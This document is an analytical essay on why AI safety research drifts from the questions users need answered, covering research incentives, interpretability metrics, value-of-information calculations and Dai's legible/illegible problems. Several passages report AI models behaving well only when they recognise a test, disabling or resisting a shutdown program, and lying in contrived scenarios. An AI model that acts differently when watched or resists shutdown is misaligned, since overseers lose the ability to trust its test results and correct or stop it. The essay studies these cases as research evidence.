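In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth offered an explanation using two imaginary new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to make a model reveal what it knows even when people can't reliably check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy work. Bob studies debate, in which two AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge who is right. He soon has some small results,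 so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

This can happen even when Bob and his funders are hardworking and honest. Funders can easily see that Bob has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely, so they reward what they can see.

The effect can build up quickly. Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and in each round funders renew 20% of the grants for hard problems and 80% for easy ones. After one round, 10 researchers remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. After two rounds, the numbers are 2 and 32, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from half to 6%.

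If 50 new people joined each side every round, the decline would eventually stop, with about 62 people working on hard problems (20%) and 250 on easy ones (80%). But if newcomers chose their topics by copying the people already in the field, the share working on hard problems would keep falling towards zero. The outcome therefore depends on both who gets a renewal and how people enter the field, and funders could check both by comparing renewal rates and new applications across topics in their own records.

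Wentworth accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones. His model implies only that researchers would drift towards them either way. If Alice is stuck, it may also be better for her to stop than to spend ten years making no progress.

He adds a psychological explanation. A researcher who does notice the hardest part of a problem may see no way to begin, turn back to something easier, and then justify the choice, for example by saying that she is solving a simplified version first or that future AI systems will deal with the rest. This is plausible but almost impossible to test as he states it, because he assumes that a researcher without one justification would have found another. A researcher with a good reason to simplify the problem would say the same things.

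Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build very powerful AI and consults two safety experts. One believes that racing is incompatible with safety, while the other's views leave some room for racing. The chief executive adopts the second, more convenient view as company policy. This resembles the commercial motive in medicine, except that a company can influence research by choosing which theory of the danger to accept, without asking for a particular result.

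### Easy to solve or easy to publish?

The main limitation of Wentworth's argument is that he assumes most researchers are working on the wrong problems. He links to other people's arguments for this and says he is not trying to convince anyone who disagrees. His model could therefore explain why researchers choose the wrong problems, but it doesn't establish that most of them do. People could apply it to almost any popular topic they had already decided was easy.

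What researchers publish fits only part of the argument. Interpretability was the largest topic among the conference papers on safety that Silva and Oduro counted, while hardly any dealt with deception and scheming. Yet the experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed thought it much more tractable to test models for deception and scheming than to work out what individual parts of a network do. If researchers simply chose tractable problems, papers on deception and scheming should be far more common.

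One explanation is that a problem can be hard to solve but easy to publish papers about. The experts were estimating how much progress the field could make with $10 million, whereas a student only needs to find something new in a small model that runs on a cheap computer. Wentworth's argument works best if "easy" means easy to produce results on, which a survey of tractability doesn't measure.

Critics of Wentworth reply that researchers solve hard problems by turning them into smaller ones they know how to approach. A researcher can't start work on the complaint that "nobody knows what is going on inside these networks" until someone turns it into a specific question, such as whether a model's internal activity can be used to detect when it is lying. Simplifying a problem is an established way to understand it, provided that somebody eventually returns to the full version.

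These critics also point out that theorists disagree about which problems are important. Someone who insists on working only on the "real" problem may spend years on one that is hard but unimportant. Decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, once took up a large part of the field's time, and the critics think much of that effort was misplaced. They guess that such stubbornness has done about as much damage as the streetlight effect, though nobody has measured either.

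The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Wentworth blames student clubs for recruiting people without enough technical training, and suggests recruiting researchers with roughly the ability of someone with a physics doctorate. His critics reply that many people with doctorates in physics and machine learning already work on alignment, and are just as likely to respond to bad incentives. The critics would rather pay people to work on problems that produce few publications. If they are right, Wentworth's own example suggests that cleverer recruits wouldn't help much, because Alice was right about her problem and still left.

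### A number to improve

Researchers also choose questions that suit the tools and measurements they already have. The most detailed account of this in AI safety comes from Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why the team changed direction after spending most of 2024 on a technique called the sparse autoencoder.

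A language model represents each word or part of a word it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. People can't tell what these numbers mean by looking at them. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations using a large dictionary of patterns. It picks out the few patterns that are present, then tries to rebuild the original numbers from them. Ideally, each pattern matches something a person can recognise, such as French text or a mention of a famous athlete.

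Researchers judged these autoencoders on reconstruction and sparsity. Reconstruction is how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals. Researchers often test it by putting the rebuilt numbers back into the model and measuring how much worse the model performs. Sparsity is how few patterns the autoencoder uses at a time. The two conflict because using more patterns makes the numbers easier to rebuild but the description harder for a person to understand.

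Suppose an autoencoder preserves 90% of a model's performance with 100 patterns per word, and a new design preserves the same 90% with only 50. The new design is better by these measurements. But a developer who wants to know whether the model is hiding something can't tell whether 90% is enough, because the missing 10% may include what she is looking for.

Nanda recalls that the team had "a number" and could "try to do better on this", and he doubts that he learned much in the first half of 2024. The team found designs with better scores and confirmed that the technique still worked on large models, but it had no way to tell what a better score would let anyone do.

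The team learned more once it switched to proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that researchers choose because success on them would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. For example, the team had expected a detector built from a few of the dictionary's patterns to work better on new kinds of text than an ordinary detector, but it mostly did not.

Autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of, but much simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team decided that autoencoders deserved less of the field's effort than they were getting. It thinks it could hardly have reached that conclusion from reconstruction and sparsity scores.

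This is one team's account of its own past, and mistakes are often easier to explain afterwards than to avoid. Still, the team had little reason to exaggerate how much time it had wasted. It also gives a more specific explanation than a general complaint about incentives, identifying the measurements that misled it and the tests that corrected them.

Proxy tasks can also mislead people. A lie detector might get a perfect score on a test where the model writes "I should lie now" before lying, but fail completely on a model that doesn't write out its plans. The team therefore recommends repeatedly checking whether success on the task would still count as progress towards the goal. It also aims to find signs of success within about two weeks, although some researchers object that this way of working steers people away from deeper discoveries.

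### When a simple method answered the question

Nanda contrasts the work on autoencoders with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in 2025. Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want) and found a rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Anyone deciding whether to release it could not tell whether it was safe or just good at spotting tests.

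Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations as it read a prompt indicating that it was being tested, and again as it read one indicating that it was talking to a real user. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave them a direction inside the model that roughly corresponded to "this is a test". They then removed some of that direction while the model took the tests again. This reduced the model's awareness of being tested, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

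The scenarios were artificial, so the 8% doesn't predict how often the model would misbehave with customers. Removing the direction might also have caused some of the bad behaviour by disturbing other concepts, though Nanda's team thinks this is unlikely. Even so, the experiment gave Anthropic good reason not to trust the 0%, which is what someone using that result most needed to know.

The method was very simple, and autoencoders did not improve on it. Nanda's team had noticed that interpretability researchers, including its own members, tend to prefer elaborate techniques because they are more satisfying to work on. This preference causes mismatch even without pressure from funders or journals. A researcher may choose a question because it lets her use a method she enjoys, and may not be drawn to an easy calculation that would help someone decide whether to release a model.

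Some questions that users now need answered have received little research simply because the problems are new. Nanda says, for example, that researchers could not have properly studied the problem of models recognising tests a year earlier, because models were not yet good enough at it.

### What journals and conferences reward

Many researchers suspect that they and their colleagues choose questions that will lead to publications. Publications help people get jobs and grants, so this incentive probably has some effect on what they study. But there is little direct evidence about its effect in AI safety research.

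One team leader told Hardy and colleagues that a paper has to beat a benchmark to get published. If so, researchers have a reason to choose problems that already have one. Publishing may also help explain why the developers Li and colleagues interviewed seldom updated their benchmarks, since a new benchmark can become a paper but an update usually can't. However, one developer who gave up on his planned improvements blamed a lack of feedback rather than the publishing system.

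Safety papers made up a growing share of those that Silva and Oduro collected, so reviewers evidently accept a good deal of safety research. But counts of published papers can't show whether researchers seldom submit studies with doctors or regulators, or whether reviewers reject them more often than studies with automated scores.

Some machine learning conferences make rejected papers and their reviews public. Investigators could use these to compare acceptance rates for different kinds of safety research, and to see how often reviewers complain that a study has too few models or no benchmark. These records omit studies that researchers never started because they expected a rejection, so someone would have to ask researchers which projects they had decided against and why.

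A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that the studies users need are often slower and more expensive to run. A student can run an automated test on ten models in a few days. To find out whether tired doctors notice a missing allergy, she would need a hospital's cooperation, ethical approval and several months of doctors' time. She might choose the automated test even if every journal preferred the study with doctors. Drug trials have a similar advantage over trials of physical or psychological treatments, which the NHS could overcome by asking for the harder studies and paying for them.

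### How a threat model gets lost

A study can also start from an important danger and end up addressing something else. Many safety researchers worry about future AI systems that are much more capable than people. They can experiment only on the models they have, and the threat they worry about may not apply to those models.

Suppose a researcher fears that a future system will pretend to share its developers' aims for months, until it can resist them. To study this, she gives a current model a fictional office job with two conflicting instructions, and finds that it lies to its manager in some conversations. The model may only have reasoned its way through a badly designed situation in which it had to disobey somebody, so she could be wrong to conclude that it is starting to develop aims of its own.

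Critics of such experiments say that researchers use the word "misaligned" both for a system that pursues its own goals and for one whose developers failed to make it do what they wanted, although the two are very different. They argue that a model writing about deception when a scenario invites it doesn't prove that future AI will scheme, just as a model writing about the oneness of the universe doesn't prove that future AI will be spiritual.

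An investigation by Nanda's team shows that the distinction can matter. The team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

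The same explanation does not cover every case. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after receiving the clearer instruction. Nanda's team could not examine those models closely, but speculates that models trained for programming may treat the shutdown program as another puzzle to solve. The critics are right that an alarming result needs further investigation, but the cause won't always turn out to be harmless.

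The critics also argue that current models are too inconsistent for tests of long-term scheming to mean much. The Sonnet 4.5 case is evidence against dismissing such tests altogether. That model recognised the tests and behaved well throughout them, consistently enough that Anthropic's results were misleading until its researchers intervened. Researchers had discussed this threat in theory for years, and it had become a practical problem for a company checking a product.

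Researchers can also lose sight of their threat model when their work turns into product safety. A researcher may begin by asking how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves, build a tool that monitors a current model, and then spend two years reducing the tool's false alarms for a company's customers. The critics consider this work valuable, but think companies would pay for it anyway and charities should save their money for research that nobody has a commercial reason to fund. They also warn that making current products safer could speed up their adoption, which would help fund the more dangerous systems the researcher was worried about.

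They give no figures for how often this happens, and their claim that companies would pay may not always hold. A company has a clear reason to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, but less reason to pay for a study showing that its own tests are unreliable. This kind of drift also may not make the mismatch worse. The monitoring tool might be exactly what a developer needs to decide on a release. It would then serve the developer but not the charity, which paid for research on a different danger.

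A researcher can guard against this by deciding before the experiment what she would conclude about the original threat from each possible result. Suppose the model in the fictional office told the truth in all 1,000 conversations. If she would still be just as worried about the future system, the experiment doesn't test the danger she set out to study, though it may still be useful to the company that sells the model.

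## Whether users' questions should decide what is studied

A gap between users' questions and published research is a fault only if research ought to follow those questions, and counting trials or papers can't show that it should. The argument for following them is that research exists to improve decisions, users know which decisions they face, and researchers can't reliably guess what users need to know.

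### The case for asking users

The claim about purpose is the easiest to defend. *The neglected heart of science policy* (Sarewitz and Pielke, 2007) points out that funders almost always justify research by the good it will do for society. American politicians, for example, support basic biology research because they expect it to improve people's health. A funder who gives this reason can hardly object when someone asks whether the research helps anybody. AI safety research is named for its practical aim, whereas people may value astronomy for its own sake.

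Sarewitz and Pielke treat research results as a supply, and the people who use them to make decisions as a source of demand. For each group of users, an investigator would ask whether anyone produces relevant information and whether the group could benefit from it. If farmers could use a better rainfall forecast and nobody makes one, researchers have missed an opportunity. If a good forecast exists but farmers don't use it, more research on forecasting won't help them. Comparing a priority list with a count of studies can easily miss this difference.

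Their main example is climate science. An American government programme spent more than $25 billion on climate research between 1989 and 2003. Politicians wanted knowledge that people could use, but scientific bodies largely set the agenda. In 2003 seven leading climate scientists wrote that the pursuit of understanding drove their field, and that they did not try to reduce uncertainty mainly to help policymakers.

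Sarewitz and Pielke then held a workshop on the carbon cycle, the movement of carbon between the air, the oceans, the soil and living things. They invited leading researchers and people who worked in city planning, energy, farming and emissions trading. Most of these users said recent advances had helped them little or not at all, and the only exception was someone developing emissions trading schemes. The users could name information that would help them, which suggests that they understood their own decisions and that researchers had not guessed what they needed.

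This was one workshop, whose organisers already suspected a mismatch, and they could not tell how much of the problem was missing research and how much was unused research. The medical evidence is better, because Boddy and colleagues could compare the questions patients with diabetes asked about their care with what researchers had studied. In AI safety, hardly anyone has asked users what they need answered, so the claim that researchers guess this badly is still mostly an assumption.

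Users' knowledge has limits too. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy a model may not know what a test could tell her about it. What people ask for also depends on what scientists tell them. Sarewitz and Pielke note that people with spinal injuries came to want research on embryonic stem cells partly because scientists had promoted it, though other routes to a cure might have been better. Similarly, officials who learn about AI mainly from AI companies could end up asking the same questions as those companies.

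### What an informed public would choose

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asks what people would want studied if they were well informed and took each other's needs seriously. He calls science "well-ordered" if researchers study what an ideal group of such people, representing everyone research affects, would choose. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility* describes how the group's members would decide. They start with different preferences, revise them as they learn more, and agree which problems matter and how much. Impartial experts estimate the chances of solving each problem, an arbitrator draws up several possible research agendas, and the group votes on them.

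Nobody has to hold this discussion. Kitcher thinks it would be a very bad idea to imitate it with a whole population, since real people are imperfect and their time is valuable. He wants institutions that arrive, by whatever means work, at roughly the same research as the discussion would.

A priority setting partnership (PSP) somewhat resembles Kitcher's discussion, because patients and clinicians hear one another's reasons before they settle the final order. But a PSP covers one area of health, so participants don't weigh tinnitus against cancer, and the method doesn't include expert estimates of whether research on a question would succeed. A PSP's list is therefore evidence of what an informed public would choose, though it may differ from that choice.

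Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, objects that nobody can know what Kitcher's group would decide. He compares the group's task with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in society. Rawls simplified the task as much as he could by having everyone want the same basic goods and choose from a short list, yet philosophers still argue about which principles they would pick. Kitcher's group has a harder task, because it has to speak for everyone in the world, including people not yet born, and decide how much to spend on every possible research project.

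Kitcher replies to critics that without an ideal, attempts to improve science would be "leaps in the dark". Larroulet Philippi answers with the economist Amartya Sen's argument that people can recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like. Someone without a complete theory of justice can still see that less discrimination makes a society more just.

Keren goes further in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (2013), arguing that neither the usual arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own reasons justify adopting the ideal.

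Sen's point is enough to settle the clearest cases. Sarewitz and Pielke cite an estimate that only about 10% of the world's medical research money goes to the diseases behind about 90% of its health problems. A group that represented everyone would be very unlikely to choose this. But Kitcher's ideal helps much less with an ordinary choice, such as whether a funder should pay for another study of deception in AI models or a study of how doctors use AI summaries.

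### What a study is worth to someone making a decision

For a single decision, a calculation from economics and statistics can show more precisely what someone needs to know. The value of information is how much better a person can expect a decision to turn out if she learns something before making it. Most importantly, information that will not change the decision has no value, as *Value-of-Information*, an introduction from Stanford's AI laboratory, states.

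Suppose a developer has a model with a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing it costs $100 million if it has the flaw and nothing if it doesn't, while holding it back costs $5 million either way. Without any research, the developer holds the model back and loses $5 million, because the expected cost of release is $10 million (0.1 × $100 million). With a perfect test, she holds it back only if it has the flaw, which lowers her expected cost to $0.5 million (0.1 × $5 million). The test is therefore worth $4.5 million to her.

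Releasing the model makes sense only if the chance of a flaw is below 5%, the point where the expected loss from release equals the loss from holding back. If a study can only place that chance somewhere between 6% and 14%, the developer will hold the model back whatever it finds. The study therefore has no value for her decision, even if it is excellent science.

The table adds a test that catches half of all serious flaws and never raises a false alarm.

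| Research available | What the developer does | Expected loss | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Holds back | 5 | – |
| A study that narrows the probability to between 6% and 14% | Holds back whatever it finds | 5 | 0 |
| One test that catches half of serious flaws | Holds back whatever it finds | 5 | 0 |
| Two such tests that miss flaws independently | Releases if the model passes both | 2.9 | 2.1 |
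| A perfect test | Releases if the model passes | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A model that passes the test that catches half of all flaws still has a 5.3% chance of a flaw (0.05 ÷ 0.95), which is just too high for release, so the test is worth nothing by itself. Passing two such tests lowers the chance to 2.7%, so the pair is worth 2.1. Judging studies one at a time can therefore undervalue research that takes several steps.

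A test's value also depends on the user's situation. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, and holding back would cost the developer 20 instead of 5. Without any research, she would then release, at an expected cost of 10. A single test that catches half of all flaws would now be worth 4 to her, because a bad result would stop her from releasing. A researcher who doesn't know whether holding back would cost her 5 or 20 can't tell whether the test is worth building.

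A user's own losses can be a poor measure of what research is worth to everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would cost the developer 40 and the public 60, and holding back the release would cost her 5. Her expected cost from release is 4, so she releases. A perfect test would save her 3.5 on average and the public 6. If funders asked only developers how much the test mattered, they would miss most of its value.

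Medical researchers already make such calculations. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* explains that the value of perfect information limits what a health service should pay for further research, as 4.5 does for the developer. In 2026 *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of interventions to treat or prevent neuropathic ulcers* applied the method to a treatment for ulcers caused by leprosy, to help decide whether more evidence would be worth its cost.

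The calculation also separates what people want from what they need to find out. The first choice of children with cancer, which was not funded, included better hospital food. But a study of hospital food would be worth nothing to them if the hospital would provide better food, or refuse to pay for it, whatever the study found.

Some guidance on testing AI follows the same reasoning. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that test developers first establish who will use the test and which decisions depend on it. *From More to Better* (2026) also says that every test should have a clear role in decisions, but adds that these can include decisions other than whether to release a system. For example, a test may show engineers which kind of bug a coding agent handles badly, so that they can improve the agent.

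A finding that something needs repair is useful only if somebody has time to repair it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that received new findings about its AI agent every two weeks but changed the version in use only three times in five months. The company may have lacked the capacity to make repairs, or it may have saved up its changes for a few large updates. If it lacked capacity, more tests would have helped little.

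The method's weakness is that it relies on people's estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose the developer thinks the chance of a flaw is 1% when it is really 10%. She plans to release the model and would value a perfect test at 0.95. The test is really worth 9.5, because it has a 10% chance of saving her 95 (the loss of 100 from the flaw, minus the loss of 5 from holding the model back). People will therefore undervalue research on the dangers they underestimate.

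### Polanyi's jigsaw

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that nobody should try to steer science towards users' needs. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared research to a huge jigsaw puzzle. If a manager gives each helper a separate pile of pieces, few pieces in any pile will fit together. The helpers do much better if they work in sight of one another, because each time someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. Scientists coordinate in a similar way by reading each other's results. A central authority would lose this advantage, because it can't know as much as all the scientists together.

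Polanyi also argued that nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme where someone asked about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, though Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy according to Einstein's equation. Polanyi concluded that people can kill or mutilate science but "cannot shape it".

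Polanyi had seen an early attempt to set research priorities. In 1945 the body that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. The Royal Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, and the universities seem to have taken little notice. The chemists had asked for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody mentioned this to Polanyi, although he was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester.

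The episode is a useful warning about lists, but it does not show that asking users would fail too. The Royal Society asked scientists which sciences they were neglecting, and did not ask farmers, doctors or manufacturers what they needed to know.

A deeper problem with Polanyi's jigsaw analogy is that it assumes everyone wants the same picture, which for his scientists is the advance of science. He judged their work by its plausibility, originality and scientific value, which included accuracy and the interest of the subject, but not by its usefulness. Even if he was right that free scientists advance science fastest, patients could still be waiting for someone to compare physiotherapy with surgery.

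Sarewitz and Pielke also dispute his history. They cite studies of technological innovation in which successful projects always involved continuing contact between the people who produced knowledge and those who used it. In nineteenth-century America, research stations brought agricultural scientists closer to farmers, though some scientists resisted at first. Fundamental science has also come from practical workers' need for better theories. Like relativity, these examples are successes chosen to support a case, but they are enough to refute the claim that nobody can shape science.

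Polanyi's argument fits AI safety badly for two further reasons. He set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, where much AI safety research takes place. He also assumed that researchers can see one another's results. When companies keep their test results private, outside researchers can't adjust their work to them, so letting everyone choose their own questions won't produce the coordination he described. Publishing more results might help with this even if nobody consulted users.

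### Discoveries nobody asked for

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, raised a related objection after Nanda's team at Google DeepMind decided to judge its work by measurable tasks. He argued that open-ended curiosity often drives the most important discoveries, and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out. If he had considered only plans that looked likely to succeed within ten years, he might have done something else.

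*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a similar complaint about research on how models work. If researchers compare every method with simpler ones on a practical task, they will keep only the methods that do best on it, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model.

Other safety researchers replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work. They think that monitoring models, limiting what they can do and improving human supervision could together prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody develops a deep theory of intelligence. Another critic pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the research that made AI dangerous.

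Ngo answered that he doesn't expect everyone to die without such a theory. But he thinks engineering without deeper understanding can do harm as well as good, and that relying on it means hoping to be lucky. So the two sides disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe. Users can name many of the improvements they need if a series of modest ones is enough, but regulators couldn't know to ask for a discovery like Newton's if that is what safety requires.

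The examples of Newton and Darwin are less persuasive than they seem, because people remember the curious researchers who succeeded. Many others followed their curiosity and found nothing useful. A funder would need to know about those researchers too to judge whether curiosity is likely to lead to useful research.

Research with unpredictable uses can still have a high expected value. A 1% chance of a discovery worth 1,000 has an expected value of 10, more than twice that of the perfect test in the earlier example. But nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or one in a million. The possibility of such discoveries is a good reason for funders to support some researchers without asking what their work is for, though it doesn't determine how many. It doesn't justify ignoring users when choosing between two tests for next year's model, because neither test is likely to be as important as a new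 theory of mechanics.

### When solving a problem removes an obstacle

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, thinks that answering users' questions can make things worse. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, published in November 2025, he calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it and would want it solved before deployment. Leaders may deploy a system without solving an illegible problem, because it is too obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked.

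The argument is that good work on a real problem can make the world more dangerous by bringing forward a system's release. Suppose leaders will release a very powerful system as soon as researchers solve problem A, and don't recognise problem B. If A takes five years to solve and B takes eight, people will live with the system for three years with B unsolved. If more researchers work on A and solve it in three years, while B still takes eight, that period grows to five years.

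If someone instead persuades the leaders that B is real, they will wait eight years and release a system with neither problem. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He thinks making it legible is usually better than working on the problem directly, because leaders may not adopt a solution to a problem they don't believe in.

Dai's examples of legible problems include a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons or says it wants to cause human extinction. He at first gave no examples of illegible problems, since most readers would not recognise them as real problems, but he later listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. Many are philosophical, such as whether AI systems will be any good at philosophy. People might one day rely on such systems to decide what is right, and a system that is excellent at programming could still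 give confident but mistaken advice about ethics.

A list of users' questions would consist almost entirely of legible problems, because people can't ask about dangers they don't recognise. If Dai is right, the list would be a poor guide to what the world needs, and a funder who followed it closely could do harm. Users are still worth consulting. Dai wants leaders to understand more of the problems before they decide, and Kitcher wants his ideal group to learn from experts before it votes, so both would object to treating uninformed questions as final.

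Dai himself reports a reply, based on the views of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, that solving some legible problems may be a step towards solving less legible ones. For example, researchers may have to learn how to align current models before they can learn how to align systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Work on current models might then lead to earlier release but also shorten the time needed to solve the harder problem.

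In the example, if solving A in three years also cut the time needed for B from eight years to five, people would live with B unsolved for two years instead of three, so the work on A would have helped. If it cut the time for B only to seven years, they would live with B unsolved for four years, and the work would have done harm. The reply therefore depends on how much the easier work contributes to the harder work, which nobody has measured.

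Dai doubts that the connection is as strong as Christiano suggests, and asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. One reader of his post also thought that solving legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example. The reader was presumably worried that a model learns to please the people who rate its answers, which makes its remaining faults harder to see.

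### Do leaders wait?

Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back a system while they can see an unsolved problem. Several readers doubted that they would. One pointed out that xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, and that about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another expected competition to push companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

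Neither point settles the matter. The Pentagon was buying a product with an embarrassing fault, which is very different from releasing a system that might escape human control, and the 20% case is a prediction. There is also some evidence on the other side. In 2025, when tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, some companies recognised the danger and added safeguards, but they released the models without waiting for anyone to show that the danger had gone.

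Most of Dai's case against working on legible problems depends on leaders delaying release until those problems are solved. Suppose instead that they will release the system after two years regardless. Solving A sooner can't bring the release forward, so it can only help. But Dai's remedy, persuading the leaders that B is real, wouldn't delay the release either, because they would ignore B as they ignored A. His remedy would work only if voters or regulators forced companies to wait.

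He replied to the doubters by limiting his argument to problems that would otherwise have delayed a release, since only work on those problems hastens it. This narrower claim is more defensible, but it covers much less of what users ask. A hospital that wants to know how often a model omits drug allergies is deciding whether to buy a product already on sale. A person whose benefit claim a model has wrongly marked as suspicious wants the mistake corrected. Answering their questions would do little to speed up the release of a more powerful system, except by making AI somewhat more profitable.

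One critic of Dai's remedy also pointed to profit, arguing that persuading one leader would not be enough, because a leader who became worried enough to slow down would face pressure from investors and might lose the job or fall behind competitors. Dai agreed that markets are a problem and that solving it would probably take international agreements or government bans.

Another critic doubted that the illegible problems matter as much as Dai thinks, arguing that if people have discussed a problem for years and nobody can describe how it would lead to a catastrophe, perhaps it wouldn't lead to one. This is a reasonable test, and a version of the demand for a threat model, but it can fail with a new technology. For example, models' ability to recognise tests was only a theoretical worry for years before it misled Anthropic.

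### Patients know their illness

Patients live with the illness that a PSP asks them about. Someone whose skin itches after dialysis knows that itching is a problem and can tell whether a treatment has helped. The head of an AI company has no such direct experience of a model hiding something, and may see no sign of it until the damage is done. Users' questions are therefore better evidence of what research would help in medicine than of what research would help with the most serious dangers from AI.

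Patients can overlook important questions too. In childhood cancer, the question about extra medicines ranked near the bottom of the list. A family in the middle of treatment can see that a child is constipated, but not what years of laxatives may do later.

In medicine, the arguments of Polanyi and Ngo apply mainly to laboratory research. A parent can't say which protein a biologist should study, so a funder would be unwise to ask parents that. But a patient choosing between physiotherapy and surgery has a question that an ordinary trial could answer. PSPs began with questions of this kind, which is probably why Polanyi's argument does little to weaken the case for them.

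Pressure from powerful users is a danger in both medical research and AI safety. Sarewitz and Pielke describe how patients' groups in the United States became good at winning money for research on particular diseases, which can leave behind people with less influence. In AI safety, the developers themselves are among the most powerful users. If funders answered only the loudest requests, they might improve companies' products while doing nothing for people wrongly refused benefits.

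Dai's argument also applies to drug development, though less strongly. A company might fix a drug's obvious side effect and get it to market before anyone discovers that it damages the heart after ten years. But doctors can then stop prescribing the drug, the harm is limited to those who took it, and delay hurts patients who need it now. Sarewitz and Pielke note that pressure from the gay rights movement led to faster testing and approval of AIDS treatments, which benefited people with the disease. A hospital can likewise withdraw a faulty AI system. Dai's warning about users' questions matters most for a system that has escaped human control, because nobody may be able to withdraw it.
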